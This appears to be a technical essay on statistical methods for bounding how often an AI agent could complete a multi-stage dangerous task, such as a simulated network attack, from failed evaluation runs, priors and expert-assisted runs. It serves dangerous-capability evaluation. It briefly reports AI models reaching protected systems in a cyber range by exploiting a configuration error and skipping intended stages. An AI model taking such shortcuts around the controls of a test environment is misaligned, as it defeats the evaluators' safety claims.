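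The next table gives the budgets for a campaign risk of at most 1 in 100 at 97.5% confidence. The rows for one and two checkpoints apply the counting bound to tasks between the two extremes.

| What the agent loses when it fails | Budget covered | Method |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | 169 stage attempts | Counting bound |
| All progress | 185 stage attempts | Computer-assisted proof |
| Progress since the only checkpoint | 20 stage attempts | Counting bound |
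| Progress since the later of two checkpoints | 12 stage attempts | Counting bound |
| Only the attempt | 10 stage attempts | Exact calculation |
| All progress | 166 complete trials | Exact calculation |

A single checkpoint, wherever it is, reduces the budget from 169 attempts to 20, so an evaluator who is unsure whether a task saves progress should assume that it does. Under full retention, forty failed tests cover a campaign only a quarter as long as the testing.

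The last row counts complete trials instead of stage attempts. A trial runs from the beginning until the agent fails or finishes, so one that ends at the third stage uses three attempts. 166 and 169 are close only because four successes in a row can start at 166 of the 169 attempts. An agent that always passes the first three stages would use four attempts in every trial, so 169 attempts would give it 42 trials.

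Any valid limit on the product can replace 1 in 16,600 in the counting bound. After one success in the forty runs, the Harris and Soms ranking gives a limit of about 1 in 3,300, which covers 36 stage attempts under full reset and six under full retention. The published credible limit of 1 in 2,700 for the all-zero record covers 30 attempts under full reset and six under full retention, although its 97.5% is a posterior probability rather than a confidence level. The Bonferroni limit of 1 in 40 exceeds the accepted risk even for a single full run.

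Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also vary the test record, the accepted risk and the confidence level. The full-reset figures below come from the counting bound, and the full-retention figures are exact.

| Failures | Accepted campaign risk | Confidence | Attempts, full reset | Attempts, full retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at each of 4 stages | 1 in 100 | 97.5% | 169 | 10 |
| 5 at each of 4 stages | 1 in 100 | 97.5% | 15 | 6 |
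| 20 at each of 4 stages | 1 in 100 | 97.5% | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 at each of 4 stages | 1 in 100 | 97.5% | 37,061 | 37 |
| 10 at each of 3 stages | 1 in 100 | 97.5% | 8 | 4 |
| 10 at each of 6 stages | 1 in 100 | 97.5% | 222,455 | 31 |
| 10 at each of 4 stages | 1 in 1,000 | 97.5% | 19 | 6 |
| 10 at each of 4 stages | 1 in 10 | 97.5% | 1,663 | 20 |
| 10 at each of 4 stages | 1 in 100 | 95% | 371 | 12 |

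Adding two stages, with ten failures at each, multiplies the full-reset budget by more than 1,300 but the full-retention budget by only three. Adding stages therefore increases the budget much less if the agent keeps its progress.

An analyst can use one record to make claims about several budgets and risks at a given confidence level without dividing the permitted error among them. All the claims rest on the same joint likelihood region, so they can be wrong only if that region does not contain the true stage probabilities.

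### How many failures a test needs

An evaluator who knows the budget in advance can reverse the calculation. Under full reset, a campaign risk of ε corresponds to a stage probability of about (ε/B)^(1/k). Since N failures divided equally among the stages limit the stage probability to about ln(1/α)/N, the evaluator needs a total of approximately

N ≈ ln(1/α) × (B/ε)^(1/k) under full reset

N ≈ ln(1/α) × B / (k! × ε)^(1/k) under full retention

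For small risks, no valid method can do noticeably better, even if it chooses each test based on earlier results. With fewer failures, some agent whose risk is just above the accepted level would pass as safe with probability greater than α.

For a four-stage task with a budget of 1,000 stage attempts and an accepted risk of 1 in 100 at 97.5% confidence, the counting bound requires 16 failures at each stage under full reset, or 64 in all. Under full retention, it requires 1,316 at each stage, or 5,264 in all, and an exact calculation reduces the total to about 4,500. Multiplying the budget by 16 would roughly double the number of failures required under full reset, but multiply it by 16 under full retention. For a million attempts and a risk of 1 in 10,000, the paper gives about 1,200 failures under full reset and 16 million under full retention.

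Steps that always succeed can reduce the number of failures needed to cover a campaign. In the paper's example, a six-step task under full reset, the first step and the last two always succeed, as scripted set-up actions might. Every return to the beginning uses an attempt on the first step, so the agent can start at most one pass for every two attempts. With this limit, 63 failures at the three uncertain stages cover a campaign of 100 attempts at a risk of 1 in 100, compared with the 78 required by the ordinary counting bound.

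### Where to put the tests

Under both full reset and full retention, the best plan for small risks is to divide the failures equally among the stages. If the agent has very few attempts, the best division can be slightly unequal. With two stages, three attempts and full reset, the agent can have two tries at the first stage but only one at the second, so the second should get slightly more tests. In the paper's example the best shares are 48.65% and 51.35%, and an equal division is only about 0.03% less efficient.

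Checkpoints can make an equal division wasteful. Suppose a four-stage task has one checkpoint, which separates one stage from the other three, and the budget is 10,000 attempts. An agent that passes each stage with probability 0.01 needs about 100 attempts to pass the single stage and about a million to pass the other three in a row. It will almost certainly pass the single stage within the budget, so its 99% failure rate there provides almost no protection.

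The evaluator should therefore test the other three stages. With 123 failures at each, or 369 in all, the counting bound puts the campaign risk below 1 in 100 at 97.5% confidence, even if the agent always passes the single stage. Another 123 failures at the single stage would add a third to the testing and hardly lower the bound. To show that this stage is a real obstacle, the evaluator would have to bound its success probability well below 1 in 10,000, which takes more than 37,000 failures.

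The single stage matters more when the budget is smaller. If the stage probability is again 0.01 and the budget is 200 attempts, an agent that used all 200 on the single stage would pass it twice on average. By the paper's formula for such intermediate cases, the single stage should get about half as many tests as each of the others.

The five-component software example by Bishop and Povyakalo also leaves one component untested, because its only critical combination includes two well-tested components. Dividing the 20,000 tests equally among three components that can keep the system running without the other two would give some combinations only 6,667 tests instead of 8,000 and raise the upper limit by 20%.

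### Conditions and checks

All these budgets assume that the agent cannot skip a stage or reach the goal by another route, and that a failure erases as much progress as it does in the probability model. Recent tests have violated the first assumption. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a configuration error in AISI's Zero Energy network let the AI models reach protected internal systems without first taking over the external computers. Counting failures at the skipped stage would have given no information about that route.

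An attempt in the campaign also has to be comparable to a test run. If evaluators stop each test after a certain number of tokens but the deployed agent can use ten times as many on a stage, its success probability may be well above the rate they measured.

The hardest condition to meet is that the cap on success probability must hold after every possible history. It fails if the agent improves with practice or if a shared cause makes several attempts succeed together. Suppose the agent learns enough from its first few failures to double its success probability at every stage, from 0.0881 to 0.176. The probability of four successes in a row becomes 16 times as high, and the risk over 169 attempts under full reset rises from about 1% to about 12%.

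This is less of a concern in some engineering tests because of how the system is designed. Before the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain opened, engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies on its computerised protection system to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 emergencies at 99% confidence. Bishop and Povyakalo explain that such a system normally resets after shutting down the reactor, so its software always starts from the same state. An AI agent that keeps notes from earlier attempts can start each new attempt from a different state.

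The forty failures provide evidence only about success rates from the prepared starts, not about the other conditions. Evaluators can check some of those conditions in other ways. They can examine the task to see what progress survives a failure, and whoever runs the agent can count its attempts. Full runs may reveal a shortcut, although not finding one does not prove that none exists. Evaluators could test the cap by comparing success rates early and late in long campaigns, but only if the agent sometimes succeeds. If the cap may fail in any way at all, the limit for even one full run is about 1 in 11, so the forty failures cannot support a campaign risk of 1 in 100 for any budget large enough to complete the task.

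## Ten tests of a two-part system: how priors on stages shape the answer

The credible limit of 1 in 2,700 for the forty failures depends on a separate uniform prior for each stage probability. Together, the four priors amount to a strong belief that the whole task is hard, even though each looks neutral for its own stage. Reliability engineers had the same problem in the 1990s, when they found that one set of tests on a two-part system gave different answers depending on whether they put their priors on the parts or on the system. They disagreed about whether Bayesian inference was at fault.

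### From stage posteriors to a product

*Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (Zuev, Beck and colleagues, 2011) sets out the calculation for subset simulation, the engineering counterpart of the stage method. If a stage probability has a uniform prior and x of n runs succeed, its posterior is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1). The analyst then needs the distribution of the product of the stage probabilities, which are independent under the posterior if their priors were independent and each stage had its own runs.

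After x successes in n tests, a stage's success probability has a posterior mean of (x + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1/12 after ten failures. With ten failures at each of four stages, the product of the four probabilities has a posterior mean of (1/12)⁴, or 1 in 20,736. Its standard deviation is 3.3 times the mean, and its distribution is so skewed that the median is about 1 in 140,000.

An analyst can use Monte Carlo simulation to find the upper limit. A computer draws one value from each stage's posterior, multiplies the four values, and repeats this many times. The 97.5% limit is the number that 97.5% of the products fall below. Its sampling error is about 4% with 10,000 repetitions and about 0.4% with a million.

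As a shortcut, Zuev and colleagues suggest replacing the posterior of the product with a single Beta distribution with the same mean and variance. They cite earlier work that found this accurate, but in subset simulation each stage normally has dozens of successes or more. For the forty failures, the fitted distribution has parameters 0.094 and 1,952. Its 97.5% limit is about 1 in 2,100, which is about 30% too high, and its median is about 1 in 5 million instead of 1 in 140,000.

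Exact formulas for the density also exist, but simulation is usually easier. *Products of Beta distributed random variables* (Dunkl, 2013) gives two series. One suits small values of the product, but it does not apply when the first parameters of two stages are equal or differ by a whole number, which excludes four identical stages. The other covers every case, but it is in powers of 1 − p, so it needs many terms when p is near zero, where almost all of this posterior lies.

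Zuev and colleagues treat the runs at a stage as independent although their simulation produces correlated ones, and they acknowledge that this generally makes the posterior too narrow. They also state that, with uniform priors, the plug-in estimate is the most probable value of the product, which is true for a single stage but not in general. After one success in one run at each of two stages, the plug-in estimate is 1, but the posterior density of the product p is −4p ln p, which peaks at about 0.37.

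### The prior that the stages imply

If a stage probability has a uniform prior, its negative logarithm has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The negative logarithm of a product of k stage probabilities is the sum of k such variables, which has a gamma distribution. Converting back to the probability scale gives the prior density of the whole task's success probability p:

(−ln p)^(k−1) / (k − 1)!

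For one stage, this density is uniform. For more stages, it rises without limit as p approaches zero, and its mean is 1/2^k. With four stages, the mean before any tests is 1 in 16, and there is an 8.7% probability that the agent's success rate is below 1 in 1,000. With ten stages, the mean is 1 in 1,024 and that probability is 84%. Under a uniform prior on the whole task, the probability would be 0.1% for any number of stages.

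Marchand (2026), in *On the Bayesian analysis of a non-identifiable Binomial model*, studies a two-stage case in which the analyst sees only whether each full run succeeded. Suppose an agent fails ten full runs and nobody records which stage failed. With a uniform prior on the whole task, the posterior mean success rate is 8.3%. Treating the task as two stages with a uniform prior on each lowers the mean to 5.8%, and four stages lower it to 2.5%. The runs provide no information about any particular stage, so the whole reduction comes from how the analyst describes the task.

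Whether this prior is cautious depends on what the product measures. Uniform priors give too low an estimate both when an engineer multiplies the reliabilities of a rocket's parts and when an evaluator multiplies an agent's stage probabilities on a dangerous task. The low estimate errs on the side of safety for the rocket, but it understates the danger from the agent.

### One failure, three answers

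Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*, illustrates the engineers' dispute with a system that works only if both its parts work. In ten tests, the first part fails once and the second never fails. He compares three ways of estimating the system's failure probability:

| Where the priors go | Where the data go | Mean failure probability |
|---|---|---|
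| Uniform on each part | Each part's own record | 0.236 |
| Uniform on the system | One system failure in ten tests | 0.167 |
| Uniform on each part, combined into a system prior | One system failure in ten tests | 0.239 |

With priors on the parts, their exact mean reliabilities are 10/12 and 11/12, which multiply to 0.764. With a uniform prior on the system, its exact mean reliability is 10/12, or about 0.833. More tests don't remove the relative gap between the two failure estimates. One failure in 100 tests would give a mean failure probability of 2.9% with priors on the parts and 2.0% with a prior on the system, a slightly larger ratio than with ten tests.

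Guarro attributes the gap to the priors. Since the system's reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities, uniform priors on the parts fix a system prior that is not uniform. An analyst therefore cannot claim ignorance of both the parts and the system. When the analyst derives the system prior from the two uniform part priors, the answer moves from 0.167 to 0.239, almost the same as the answer from the parts' own records.

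Guarro attributes the small remaining difference in his graphs to an approximation in his calculation. But the exact means also differ, because one system failure in ten tests could mean that the first part failed, the second, or both. The mean of 0.239 averages over these possibilities, and it is slightly higher than 0.236 because a double failure would raise the estimated failure probability more.

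### A defect in Bayesian inference?

Philipson, who raised the problem in the 1990s, considered it more serious. In *The "Bayesian Anomaly" and Its Practical Mitigation* (2008), he calls it a fundamental logical problem in the Bayesian analysis of series systems. He objects that the same priors and test results give different mean failure probabilities at the system and part levels, whereas in classical statistics they agree. In Guarro's example, the classical estimate of reliability is 9/10 whether it is calculated from the system or from its parts (9/10 × 10/10). Philipson thought the problem could not be fully resolved and proposed a practical procedure for making the means and variances consistent. According to *Copula-Based Bayesian Reliability Analysis* (2021), he also called for a basic restructuring of the Bayesian procedure, and several other researchers disagreed.

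Guarro replies that the analyses start from different priors. This explains the gap between 0.236 and 0.167, but not every case Philipson describes, because Philipson still finds a difference when he derives the system prior from the part priors. Unequal priors can make that difference large. Suppose that in Guarro's example the first part has a Beta prior worth 99 earlier successes and one failure, while the second still has a uniform prior. Updating each part on its own record then gives a mean system failure probability of 10.0%. Combining the same priors into a system prior and updating it on one system failure gives 16.8%.

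The two figures are consistent because they rest on different information. An analyst who knows only that the system failed once will mostly blame the doubtful second part. If the second part had caused the failure, the mean would be 17.4%, and if both had failed together, 18.2%. Weighting these two cases and the 10.0% by their probabilities gives 16.8%. Learning from a test report which part failed therefore changes the estimate for the same reason any other evidence would. Philipson is right that the level of analysis matters, but the example gives no reason to change the rules of Bayesian inference.

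Analysts have to choose between the part level and the system level. *Aggregation Error in Bayesian Analysis of Reliability Systems* describes disagreement between the two as almost inevitable. It recommends the parts' records for accuracy and the system record for economy, and derives bounds on the error that are never more than twice its true size.

Guarro gives a practical reason to start with the whole system when setting priors. Analysts can defend a range of 1% to 10% for the failure probability of a typical large American launch vehicle because many have flown. They have no comparable record for a valve or circuit board under the vibration and heat of a launch. Forecasts built from generic data on parts can underestimate the failure probability by a factor of ten or more. Evaluators of AI agents may be in a similar position if they have full-run results from earlier models on comparable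 tasks but no record for a newly defined stage.

### Priors that fit together

To spread a prior on the whole task over its stages, the analyst has to choose stage priors whose product has the intended distribution. A theorem that Rao published in 1949 gives a simple way to do this. Suppose the first stage has a Beta prior with parameters a₁ and b₁, the second has a₂ and b₂, and

a₁ = a₂ + b₂

The product of the means is a₁/(a₁ + b₁) × a₂/(a₂ + b₂), which simplifies to a₂/(a₁ + b₁) because a₁ equals a₂ + b₂. The mean of every higher power simplifies in the same way, and these means determine the distribution, so the product has a Beta distribution with parameters a₂ and b₁ + b₂. *Beta-Product Poisson-Dirichlet Processes* (Bassetti, Casarin and Leisen, 2011) gives the proof for any number of variables.

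If the prior stands for imaginary earlier runs, the condition is that the number of imaginary runs entering the second stage equals the number that passed the first. *Copula-Based Bayesian Reliability Analysis* reports the same condition for a machine with a back-up part, where the imaginary failures of the main part must equal in number the imaginary trials of the back-up.

For a uniform prior on the whole task, the last stage's first parameter has to be 1 and the second parameters have to add up to 1. Dividing the latter equally among k stages gives stage i the prior

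Beta(1 + (k − i)/k, 1/k)

With four stages, the first parameters are 1.75, 1.5, 1.25 and 1, and every second parameter is 0.25. The prior means are 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5, which multiply to 1/2.

When the data come from full runs, the real runs that enter each stage are the ones that passed the stage before, so the priors still fit together after the update. The intermediate counts then cancel in the product, as they do in the plug-in estimate. In the invented record for the simulated network attack, 9, 7, 4 and 3 of ten runs passed the four blocks in turn. Priors that fit together give a posterior mean of 4/12, or 0.33, the same as if the analyst had ignored the blocks, while separate uniform priors give 0.22. In Guarro's example, priors that fit together give a failure probability of exactly 1/6 if the part that never failed comes first.

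### The forty failures again

With prepared starts, the cancellation is incomplete because every stage has its own ten runs. After the forty failures, the stage posteriors have the same first parameters as before and a second parameter of 10.25. Their means are 0.146, 0.128, 0.109 and 0.089, and the posterior mean for the whole task is 1 in 5,559, almost four times as high as with separate uniform priors.

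An identity in *Circumspheres of sets of n+1 random points* (2018), a paper on random geometry, also gives the upper limit without simulation. When the first parameters rise in steps of 1/k and the second parameters are all equal, the product of k Beta variables is the kth power of a single Beta variable. Here that variable has parameters 4 and 41, and 97.5% of its distribution lies below 0.187. Raising 0.187 to the fourth power gives a credible limit of about 1 in 825, compared with 1 in 2,700 for the separate uniform priors.

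The next table divides forty failures equally among different numbers of stages and gives the posterior mean under each prior.

| Stages | Prior mean, uniform on each stage | Posterior mean, uniform on each stage | Posterior mean, uniform on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 42 | 1 in 42 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 484 | 1 in 315 |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 20,736 | 1 in 5,559 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 5.8 million | 1 in 221,000 |
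| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 60 million | 1 in 816,000 |

With ten stages, the choice of prior changes the estimate by a factor of 74. But most of the decline down the table remains even when we hold the prior on the whole task fixed. That decline depends on the same assumptions as the joint confidence limit.

Priors other than the fitted ones also make the prior on the whole task uniform. Guarro notes that the division is not unique without further information. If the analyst expects the last stage to be the hardest and gives it a second parameter of 0.7, with 0.1 for each of the others, the posterior mean for the forty failures is 1 in 3,400. If the first stage gets the 0.7 instead, the mean is 1 in 9,800.

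These priors also have the drawback of making forty failures very improbable. For an average agent to finish half its attempts, it has to be very good at every stage. At the last of the four stages, the prior gives a 56% probability to a success rate above 90%. Forty failures have a probability of 1 in 14,641 under separate uniform priors, and about 1 in 95 million under the fitted priors. An evaluator who expected something like the all-zero record has good reason to reject a uniform prior on the whole task, but should say so openly instead of letting the number of stages determine the prior.

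### How much the limit depends on the prior

Walter, Aslett and Coolen (2016), in *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors*, warn that a posterior can conceal a conflict between the prior and the data. In their example, the prior for a component is equivalent to eight earlier tests with a success rate of 0.75. If 12 of 16 new tests succeed, the posterior mean is 0.75, and if none succeed, it is 0.25. The posterior is equally narrow in both cases, even though the data strongly contradict the prior in the second.

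They also reject the uniform prior as an expression of ignorance, because it commits the analyst to an average success rate of one half. They instead use a set of Beta priors and report the range of results. With prior means between 0.7 and 0.8 and strengths between one and eight imaginary tests, 12 successes in 16 tests give posterior means between 0.73 and 0.77. No successes in 16 tests give a range of 0.04 to 0.27, so the interval now widens when the data conflict with the priors.

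For the forty failures, a similar set of priors gives each stage an independent Beta prior worth at most two imaginary runs, with a mean anywhere from almost 0 to almost 1. This set includes the uniform prior, the fitted priors and the Jeffreys prior, which is worth one run. The highest results come from a prior worth nearly two successes and no failures.

| Prior for the four stages | Posterior mean | 97.5% upper credible limit |
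|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys on each stage | 1 in 234,000 | about 1 in 29,000 |
| Uniform on each stage | 1 in 20,736 | about 1 in 2,700 |
| Uniform on the whole task, divided equally | 1 in 5,559 | about 1 in 825 |
| Highest in the set | 1 in 1,296 | about 1 in 240 |

Every prior in the table is weak by the usual standards, yet the highest upper limit is about 120 times the lowest. An evaluator who wants a claim that holds for the whole set can report the highest, 1 in 240. The set has no useful lower limit because some of its priors put the success rate arbitrarily close to zero, but a safety claim requires only an upper limit.

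Some critics of Bayesian risk analysis would go further. Guarro describes an argument by Ferson and Ginzburg about two unknown quantities, one between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. They argue that the analyst knows only that the product lies between 0.06 and 0.20, and that assuming uniform distributions for the two quantities creates an unjustified peak in the middle of that range. For an agent about which nothing is known, their method would give a range of 0 to 1. Test data can narrow this range only with a rule for deciding which values the data exclude, such as a confidence limit.

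More testing does not remove the dependence on the prior if the agent keeps failing. Zuev and colleagues observe that the prior hardly matters in large samples, which is true in absolute terms because all the estimates approach zero, but their ratios do not approach 1. After n failures, the posterior mean for one stage is 0.5/(n + 1) under the Jeffreys prior, about half the 1/(n + 2) under the uniform prior. Over four stages, the estimates differ by a factor of 11 after ten failures at each stage and by a factor of almost 16 after 1,000. A few successes at every stage would bring this ratio closer to 1.

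### Error rates of the credible limits

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues decline to compare the published limit of 1 in 2,700 with their own confidence limits, because credible limits do not guarantee an error rate. But the error rate is easy to calculate for particular agents.

The Jeffreys limit is too low too often even for the all-zero record. An agent that passes each stage with probability 0.077 completes the task slightly more often than the limit of once in 29,000 attempts. It fails all forty runs in 4% of tests, which exceeds the nominal error rate of 2.5%. The uniform stage priors do better on this record, because an agent whose success rate is just above their limit of 1 in 2,700 fails all forty runs in at most 0.3% of tests.

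But the uniform stage priors fail when the agent is good at most of the stages. Suppose it always passes the first three and passes the last with probability 0.23. In 7.3% of tests, it fails all ten runs at the last stage. The three perfect records still leave some doubt about the first three stages, which lowers the upper credible limit for the whole task to about 0.225, below the true rate. The limit therefore falls below the true rate about three times as often as it nominally should.

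With the fitted priors, the same record gives the whole task a Beta(1, 11) posterior, as if the analyst had tested only the last stage. The upper limit is 0.285, which is high enough to include this agent's true rate. The limit can still be too low for another agent, since one with a true rate just above 0.285 fails all ten runs at the last stage in 3.5% of tests.

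## Stages passed with expert help: joining assistance and stage runs in one posterior

When an agent fails every run at a stage, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. An evaluator can get more evidence by helping the agent and recording how much help it needs. Where unaided runs had failed, Phuong and colleagues used expert selection, which they called "expert best-of-N". At each step, the model proposed several options for its next message, and a human expert picked the first one that seemed likely to make progress.

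### The charge for help

Højmark and colleagues explain how the method converts these picks into a success rate. The evaluator sorts the options by the probability the model gives them, most probable first, and assigns log₂(i(i + 1)) bits to picking option i. An event of probability w carries −log₂ w bits, so a pick at position i counts as an event of probability 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities add up to 1 over all positions. The estimated success rate for the task is the product of the picks' probabilities over all the steps of the run.

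Even the first option counts as one bit, which halves the estimate. The estimate for a twenty-step run would therefore be about one in a million even if the expert accepted the first option at every step.

Højmark and colleagues tested expert selection on their ten agent tasks, with three assisted runs per task and 16 options at each step. They left failed runs out of the average because a success rate of zero would correspond to infinitely many bits. Leaving them out raises the average, but the score was still below the success rate of full runs in all ten tasks, often by a wide margin. In freon volume, the agent found the right answer in 91% of full runs, while expert selection gave 0.2%. In double then double, the easiest task, the figures were 96% and 0.4%. The 0.4% is about 1/2⁸, the score for picking the first option at each of eight steps. The scores also fail to rank the tasks correctly,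 since their rank correlation with the outcome-graded success rates is about 0.06.

The paper also argues that no fixed conversion from bits to success rates can work. An evaluator can add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" after finding a bug, until its bit count matches that of a hard task. Each step adds at least one bit but hardly changes the success rate, so the two tasks still have very different success rates, and no formula based on the count can be right for both. Counting the bits differently might reduce the problem, but the researchers do not expect that to remove it.

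This argument applies to the total number of bits, but an evaluator who keeps the picks for each step can still use them to estimate how often the agent would pass that step without help.

### A likelihood for the expert's picks

The following derivation, which is not part of the published method, starts from the chance q that a single option is useful at a given step. If the options are independent and in random order, the first useful one is at position i with probability

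q(1 − q)^(i−1)

because i − 1 useless options have to come before it. With a uniform prior on q, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters 2 and i, and its mean is 2/(i + 2). If none of the 16 options is useful, the probability is (1 − q)^16 and the posterior mean is 1/18, so failed runs provide evidence too.

| First useful option | Success rate from the bit charge | Posterior mean, uniform prior |
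|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/20 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 1/72 | 1/5 |
| 16 | 1/272 | 1/9 |
| None of 16 | run excluded | 1/18 |

The two columns are closely related because averaging q(1 − q)^(i−1) over a uniform prior gives exactly 1/(i(i + 1)), so the bit charge measures how surprising the pick was to someone who knew nothing about q. The method then treats this probability of the data as the agent's chance of passing the step. Before the test, the probability that the first option is good enough is one half, but once the analyst has seen that it is, they have reason to think that q is high.

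The size of the resulting error depends on the share of options at a step that are useful. If 90% are useful, the factor 1/(i(i + 1)) averages 0.47 over repeated picks, and if half are useful, it averages 0.31. If only 1% are useful, it averages 0.0096, close to the true rate of 0.01. Most of the underestimate therefore comes from easy steps, and long tasks contain many of them. At hard steps, leaving out failed runs causes an overestimate. With 1% useful options, 85% of sets of 16 contain none. If the runs with those sets fail and are dropped, the remaining runs average 0.062, about six times the true rate.

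Even with the correct likelihood, a long task needs a careful choice of priors. For the twenty-step run, separate uniform priors on the steps give a posterior mean probability of success of (2/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3,300. If the analyst assumes that all steps share the same q, with a uniform prior, the result is 21/41, or about 0.51. With the options in random order, the expert's first option is the message an unaided agent would have sent, so this run is equivalent to one successful full run. A uniform prior on the whole task's success probability, with step priors chosen to be consistent with it, gives 2/3.

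### Sorted options and mistaken experts

In the actual procedure, the expert reads the options from most to least probable, whereas an unaided agent sends a message drawn at random from the model's distribution. Suppose four of 16 options are useful. In random order, the first useful one is at position 3.4 on average. If sorting puts all four first, the expert picks option 1 and the posterior mean is 0.67. If it puts them last, the expert picks option 13 and the mean is 0.13. Useful messages may be sorted last if they are long, because each additional token lowers a message's total probability.

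The evaluator can avoid this problem by shuffling the options before the expert reads them. If the expert has time to judge all 16, the evaluator can use the number of useful options instead of the position of the first useful one. Four useful options out of 16, in any order, give a posterior mean of 5/18, or about 0.28.

The expert can also be wrong about which options help. If the expert accepts a useful option with probability s and a useless one with probability f, each option is accepted with probability

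sq + (1 − q)f

and the position of the pick provides evidence only about this number. Suppose 2% of options are useful, and the expert accepts 90% of those and 5% of the rest. The acceptance rate is 6.7%, more than three times q, and only about a quarter of accepted options are useful. An expert who rejects unfamiliar but workable approaches makes q look too low. The product of the step probabilities can also be too low if the agent is able to recover from a bad step, since the likelihood treats every useless option as fatal.

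Wilson, Graves and colleagues (2006), in *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment*, describe a similar problem with manufactured items. Inspectors first examined items they had not chosen at random, and later took random samples from some production lots. The analysts added a parameter for how much more likely inspectors were to choose items with a certain feature for the first sample, and estimated it together with the share of all items that had the feature. The data did not show whether inspectors had favored or avoided such items, but using both samples still made the estimate of the share more precise. Wilson and colleagues advise modelling the selection process directly if it is understood. In expert selection, the evaluator knows the sorting rule but usually not the expert's error rates.

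### Adding the unaided failures

Suppose a stage depends on one decisive choice, the agent has failed ten unaided runs there, and in one assisted run the expert picked option 5 from a shuffled list. Each unaided run is one draw that was not useful, so all the evidence together has probability

(1 − q)^10 × q(1 − q)^4 = q(1 − q)^14

This is the likelihood of one success in 15 draws. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 2/17, or 0.118, and the 97.5% upper credible limit is 0.302.

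Replacing the unaided runs with the assisted one discards ten draws. The posterior mean is then 0.286 and the upper limit 0.641, more than twice as high. Leaving out the assisted run changes the upper limit less, to 0.285. But the assisted success is strong evidence against very small values of q, so including it raises the lower end of the 95% credible interval from 0.002 to 0.016.

The same calculation extends to the record of ten failures at each of four stages. Suppose one assisted run passed all four, with the first useful option at positions 4, 2, 7 and 3. (These positions are invented.) If each stage again depends on one choice and has its own uniform prior, the results are:

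| Evidence | Estimated success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|
| Forty unaided failures | 1 in 20,736 |
| Assisted run alone, bit charge | 1 in 80,640 |
| Assisted run alone, likelihood | 1 in 68 |
| Both, likelihood | 1 in 3,990 |

After the agent succeeds with help, replacing its unaided failures with the bit charge would lower the estimate to about a quarter of its former value, whereas the joined posterior raises it about fivefold.

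Most stages need several useful choices in a row, and a failed run may not reveal which choice was wrong. Wilson and colleagues give a likelihood from reliability testing that handles this problem. For each test, the engineer lists the components known to have worked, those known to have failed, and a group in which at least one failed. The probability of the result is the product of the success probabilities of the components known to have worked, the failure probabilities of those known to have failed, and one minus the product of the success probabilities in the uncertain group.

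For a stage with two steps, an unexplained failure therefore has probability 1 − q₁q₂. Suppose the expert picked options 1 and 6 in one assisted run. On its own, this run gives a mean stage probability of 0.167, and ten unexplained failures lower it to 0.080. If transcripts show where the ten runs failed, the mean is 0.103 if all of them passed the first step and failed at the second, and 0.038 if all of them failed at the first. The same ten failures can therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of almost three, depending on what the transcripts show.

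Assisted runs can also provide starting states for the next stage. The expert gets the agent through a difficult stage by picking messages the agent could have written itself, so the resulting state may resemble the agent's own work more closely than a human-written solution does, though the expert may still steer the agent into better positions than it would usually reach alone.

### Adding full runs

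Engineers have long combined tests of components with tests of whole systems. Wilson and colleagues multiply the likelihoods of all the tests by the prior and sample from the posterior by computer. For an agent, X successes in N separate full runs contribute the factor P^X(1 − P)^(N−X) to the likelihood, where P is the product of the stage probabilities. If the evaluator has already entered a full run stage by stage, entering its final result too would count the same data twice.

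Botts (2024), in *Bayesian Statistics*, describes a simple way to do the calculation, based on a method by Rubin. The computer draws a value of P from the stage posteriors and simulates the full runs with that success rate. It keeps the draw only if the simulated number of successes equals the observed number. The kept draws are an exact sample from the joined posterior, so there is no need to approximate the product by a single Beta distribution.

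If every full run succeeded, the agent passed every stage in every run, so the analyst can update each stage posterior directly without this procedure. If some runs succeeded and others failed, the analyst cannot tell which stages the agent failed and needs the simulation. The simulation is slow when the observed result was improbable, because it discards most draws. Weighting each draw by the probability of the observed result, instead of keeping or discarding it, avoids most of this waste.

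With uniform stage priors and the forty failures, 100 failed full runs would lower the estimate from 1 in 20,736 to about 1 in 21,700. One successful full run would raise it to 1 in 1,785. But such a success has a probability of only 1 in 20,736 under the stage model, so the evaluator should first check whether the model is wrong. The agent may have skipped a stage, or the prepared starts may have been harder than the states it reaches by itself.

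In one example, Wilson and colleagues simulate ten tests of a three-component system and 20 tests of each component, recording the time until failure. The posterior for the system's reliability is less uncertain than the posterior for any component's reliability. They add that 60 more system tests, or even 20, would have helped more than the component tests did.

The comparison with 20 system tests is doubtful under its own assumptions. If components behave the same way alone as in the system, an analyst could combine the 60 component results into 20 sets of three and work out when a system made of each set would have failed. Under that assumption, 20 tests of each component cannot be less informative on average than 20 system tests. Full system tests are more valuable to an engineer who doubts the assumption, and an evaluator using prepared starts often has reason to doubt it.

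### What a hint leaves unknown

Instead of choosing among the agent's own options, a helper can give the agent a hint. Write r for the agent's success probability with the hint and h for the chance that it would find the same information unaided. If it cannot pass the stage without that information, its unaided success probability is

p = h × r

Runs with the hint provide evidence about r, but not about h. Suppose the agent fails ten unaided runs and passes six of ten with the hint. With a uniform prior, r has a posterior mean of 0.58. The estimate of p is then about 0.6% if the analyst believes the agent would find the hint once in 100 attempts, and about 0.06% if the analyst believes it would do so once in 1,000. Ten unaided failures are likely under either belief, so they are little help in choosing between them. If the analyst instead gives h a uniform prior, the posterior mean of p is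 0.082. The ten unaided failures alone give 0.083, so the hinted runs barely change the estimate. The evaluator could learn more about h from transcripts that show how often the agent finds the information by itself.

Failures with the hint are more useful because they can limit p without assuming anything about h, as long as the hint never makes the agent worse. Ten unaided and ten hinted failures then count as twenty failures, and the 97.5% upper confidence limit on p falls from 0.308 to 0.168.

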